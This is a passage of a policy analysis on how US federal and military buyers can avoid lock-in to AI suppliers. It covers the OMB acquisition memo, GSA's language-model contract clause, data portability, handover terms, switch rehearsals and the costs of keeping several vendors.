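The broadest federal policy against AI lock-in is *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government*, a memo in which the White House budget director, Vought (2025), told agencies to put protections against it into their AI contracts. The memo covers contracts from solicitations issued on or after September 30, 2025, and older contracts when an agency exercises an option after that date. An OECD analyst added it to the OECD's policy database in July 2026 as *OMB AI Acquisition Guidance (M-25-22)* (2026), which is weak evidence that it was still in force then.

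The memo exempts intelligence agencies and any AI that is part of a national security system, so it would probably cover the office assistant but neither of the other two contracts, which are much harder to leave.

GSA has a newer, more detailed clause for contracts that involve large language models. It announced the final version on September 28, 2026, and the clause took effect on October 19, according to Inside Government Contracts. The clause is a class deviation, a departure from GSA's own purchasing regulation that works as policy until the agency withdraws it or completes a formal rule. Contracting officers may add the clause to existing contracts but don't have to (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

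GSA planned to add the clause to its Multiple Award Schedule in November, according to the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). A military office that buys from the schedule could then get these protections. The Pentagon's prototype agreements with AI developers are not GSA contracts, so the clause would apply to them only if the parties chose to include it.

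For the targeting platform and the classified model, the buyer has to rely mainly on Pentagon policy. The January 2026 strategy memo tells managers to insist on modular systems, and the August 2025 guidance tells them to plan for the rights they will need. Neither document gives an agency rights against a supplier until the agency and supplier write those rights into an agreement.

### Keeping several suppliers ready

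A buyer's first chance to keep its exit open is when it decides how many suppliers to approve. Emil Michael told reporters in September that his "number one idea is to get multiple models", as Vincent reported. He pointed out that the developer with the best model changes from month to month, so a military that relies on one company could be stuck with a model that has fallen behind.

A second supplier shortens the exit only if its product is ready to use. In the targeting example, suppose the agency spends $2 million a year to keep a rival model authorized and its workflows up to date. Rebuilding then takes four weeks instead of 14, and testing takes two instead of eight. The exit shortens from 36 weeks to 20, and rebuilding costs $5 million less.

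Those savings alone justify the spare's price only if the chance of having to leave in a given year is above 40 percent. But the spare also cuts the wait after a supplier's sudden departure from 23 weeks to seven. If each of the 16 weeks saved is worth $1 million to the command, the spare pays for itself at a yearly chance of just under 10 percent. That favors a spare for targeting in wartime, but wouldn't justify one for a tool that people can do without for a few months.

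Using two models also protects the agency less than it appears to if both run in the same company's cloud or through the same prime contractor's software. An assessor should check for this overlap before counting the second supplier as a way to exit the contract.

### Portable data and prompts

Next, the buyer has to decide what it can take with it if it changes vendors. Vought's memo tells agencies to seek contract terms on data and model portability, knowledge transfer, clear licensing and pricing, and rights to code and models produced under the contract. When an agency runs independent evaluations, it must use data it has defined itself, which the vendor should not be able to see. The agency can reuse that data to test a replacement.

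According to Alston Privacy, the June 2026 draft of GSA's clause defined government data to include everything the government submits to a model and everything the model generates in performing the contract. That would include users' prompts. But the final version does not count some technical records as outputs, and it lets the supplier keep its "background data", such as a knowledge base it built before the contract. An agency could therefore keep its prompts and answers but lose the knowledge base that made the answers useful.

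The June draft also called for exports in open or standard machine-readable formats, without proprietary barriers to moving. An agency that wants this should write it into the order rather than assume the final clause provides it.

The clause's deletion rule could make an exit harder if officials are careless. According to *AI Contracts Need a Model Evaluation Window* (Zava, 2026), when a contract closes, the supplier must permanently delete government data and custom work, including tuned weights, unless the government directs otherwise in writing. This protects secrets, but it could also destroy the only copy of something a successor needs, such as the training examples in the third case. The agency should export those materials and check that they work before deletion begins. Vought tells agencies to start planning such transfers as soon as they decide not to extend a contract.

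### Open interfaces

An interface that other companies can use keeps down the cost of rebuilding, provided the buyer asks for it before the supplier designs the system. Vought's memo suggests favoring bids with well-defined interfaces and thorough documentation, and suppliers that avoid minimum spending requirements, exclusive discounts and tying one product to another. Such terms can keep an agency with a supplier even when the software would be easy to replace.

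For agents, GSA's clause requires suppliers to provide, through a documented interface, a summary of the steps the system records. The summary covers intermediate actions, the sources the agent consulted and which model handled a request. A replacement team could use it to work out what the old agent did, but not why the model chose each step.

BSA, a software industry group, objected that companies providing a language model as a service probably couldn't comply with the draft clause unless they built and ran a custom system for the government. The objection has some merit, since a reseller can't document or preserve a model it doesn't control. Under the final version, if an outside developer retires a model, the contractor must notify the agency within five business days of hearing about it and make its best efforts to provide the successor.

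### A handover clause

A handover clause should last as long as the steps that need the old supplier. In the targeting example, those steps are testing and running both models, which take 16 weeks (112 days). The standard procurement clause provides up to 90 days of handover services, which would leave the agency about three weeks short.

GSA's clause requires a supplier to use reasonable efforts, before replacing a model, to give the agency access to both the old and new ones for at least 30 days for a major version and 15 days for a minor one. This overlap helps with upgrades from the same supplier, but the clause doesn't oblige the supplier to help the agency move to a competitor. A buyer who wants that help needs a separate term.

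Ordinary commercial notice is also short compared with the time a complicated exit takes. Zava notes that on September 30, 2026, Anthropic gave developers 61 days' notice that it would retire a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5. That would just cover the office assistant's eight-week exit, but the targeting platform would need more than four times as long to change suppliers. OpenAI had scheduled its model-testing tools to shut down on the same day, so a team using them might have had to replace its tests as well as its model.

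The final GSA clause lets the government suspend use of a model at any time, while the June draft allowed suspension only until the supplier had dealt with performance problems. GSA also capped what a contractor owes for decommissioning costs after a termination for cause at 25 percent of the affected order's value. For a one-year, $1.3 million order for the office assistant, the cap would be $325,000. Even if the whole $1.4 million exit cost counted as decommissioning, the government would recover less than a quarter of it.

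### A rehearsed switch

The estimate is a guess until someone tries part of the exit. In the targeting example, the command could move 200 of its 2,000 analysts to the rival model for two days and record what breaks. If those analysts did only half their usual work, the rehearsal would cost about $128,000, or one percent of the estimated exit cost. The command should keep the old model running alongside so that no real targeting decision depends on the trial.

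A rehearsal can find connections that nobody wrote down, and it tests whether the supplier's export opens in another program. The assessor can also time at least some of the steps. But a two-day rehearsal won't show how users cope with a new model over several months, and staff who know the date can prepare.

In his memo, Vought asks agencies to evaluate AI systems regularly and, where practicable, to decide in advance what would make them stop using one, but he does not require a rehearsal. GSA's clause lets the government run its own automated tests on the system its users actually have, which helps it compare the old product with a new one. An agency could combine these into a yearly exercise, but it would have to find the staff and money.

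### Costs and objections

Dividing the work between suppliers can discourage them from investing in it. Suppose a firm must spend $3 million to adapt its model to a mission and keeps 40 percent of its revenue after running costs. An order of $10 million would leave it $1 million ahead. If the agency split the order evenly between two such firms, each would keep $2 million, which is $1 million less than the adaptation costs, so neither would adapt its model. The agency could pay for the adaptation itself, but it would have to pay both firms, for a total of $6 million.

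Events after the Pentagon's break with Anthropic suggest the opposite, at least for start-ups. Stone reported in April 2026 that investors who had shown no interest in small defense AI companies were now approaching them. Smack Technologies, which had 19 employees, said the military was asking for demonstrations and wanted to move faster. Start-ups benefit from advertising demand, and calls from generals may not lead to contracts. Still, the break seems to have made investors more hopeful about the market, since it showed that the largest supplier could lose its place.

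The objection is weakest for general-purpose models, which developers improve for their commercial customers anyway. It is much stronger for tuning on classified data, because a small order may be a firm's only return on that work. An agency could reasonably keep several general models available and pay one firm at a time for the specialized work, as long as the agency owns the examples and the tests.

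Easy switching also weakens a developer's power to limit how the military uses its model. If another supplier can take over within weeks, the main effect of refusing a use is that the developer loses the contract. Anyone who sees such refusals as a useful safeguard will want at least some limits to come from law, so that they apply to every supplier.

An agency that can easily move between AI companies may come to depend more on AI itself. One official with access to GenAI.mil told Vincent that staff must run each piece of work through AI at least once before bringing it in, because the official wants them to learn the skill. But if a whole office works this way for years, it may lose the ability to do the job without AI. Having four suppliers won't help then if a security flaw or a new law affects all of them.

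An assessor can also estimate what it would take to stop using frontier AI altogether. Suppose the targeting model lets 2,000 analysts do work that once took 3,000. Switching to another model takes 36 weeks. Doing without any model would mean finding 1,000 more analysts, waiting about 35 weeks for those who need a Top Secret clearance, and then teaching them skills that the present staff may no longer practice. The command could preserve some of those skills by having a few teams work without the model for a week each year, though their work would be slower that week.
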